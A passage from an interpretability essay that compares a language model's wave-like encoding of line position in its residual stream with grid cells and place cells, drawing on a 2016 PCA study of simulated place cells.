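The conversion also works in the other direction. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) applied PCA to the activity of 625 model place cells as a simulated animal moved around a box. They joined the opposite edges of the box, so the similarity of two cells depended only on the distance between their fields. This makes the similarity matrix circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, by the same argument that explains the ringing in Haiku. The first 35 components accounted for about 90% of the variance.

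These waves formed square patterns, unlike those of real grid cells. When Dordek and colleagues did not allow negative connections, the patterns became hexagonal. In about 1,500 simulations, the average score for hexagonal regularity was 1.07 with this constraint and 0.30 without it. The hexagons also depended on the inputs averaging zero, since ordinary bell-shaped place fields did not produce them. The grid spacing was about 7.5 times the place fields' width parameter.

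A compressed code for position can thus ring even if the cells it summarizes do not. *Neurally-plausible radial basis kernels using distributed Fourier embeddings* (2026) reports a related effect, in which the similarity between two positions oscillates with distance when grid-like components encode them. The oscillation fades as the space gains dimensions, but position in a line of text has only one.

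In this respect Haiku's residual stream is more like grid cells than place cells. Its count curve consists largely of waves with different periods, and no single direction marks one stretch of the line. The match is still loose. Each grid cell fires at many places across a large space, and the spacing between those places grows by a factor of about 1.42 from one group of cells to the next. Haiku's slowest waves complete only a few cycles in 150 characters. The hexagonal firing pattern of grid cells also has no counterpart on a line, and values in the residual stream, unlike firing rates, can be negative.

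Since each code can produce the other, finding one does not show which came first. The order is still unsettled in the brain. Dordek and colleagues point out that place cells receive signals from grid cells. They also note that place cells appear earlier in development and that grid patterns disappear when experimenters inactivate place cells. The order is clearer in Haiku, because attention heads build the curve directly from token lengths and researchers derive the ten features from that curve.

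A sparse, non-negative description of a curved quantity tends to consist of local, overlapping fields, whatever system computes it, which explains the resemblance to place cells. The comparisons with number and time suggest a cause for the widening that researchers could test by measuring its rate. The comparison with boundary cells has no shared theory behind it so far, so it only describes a similarity.
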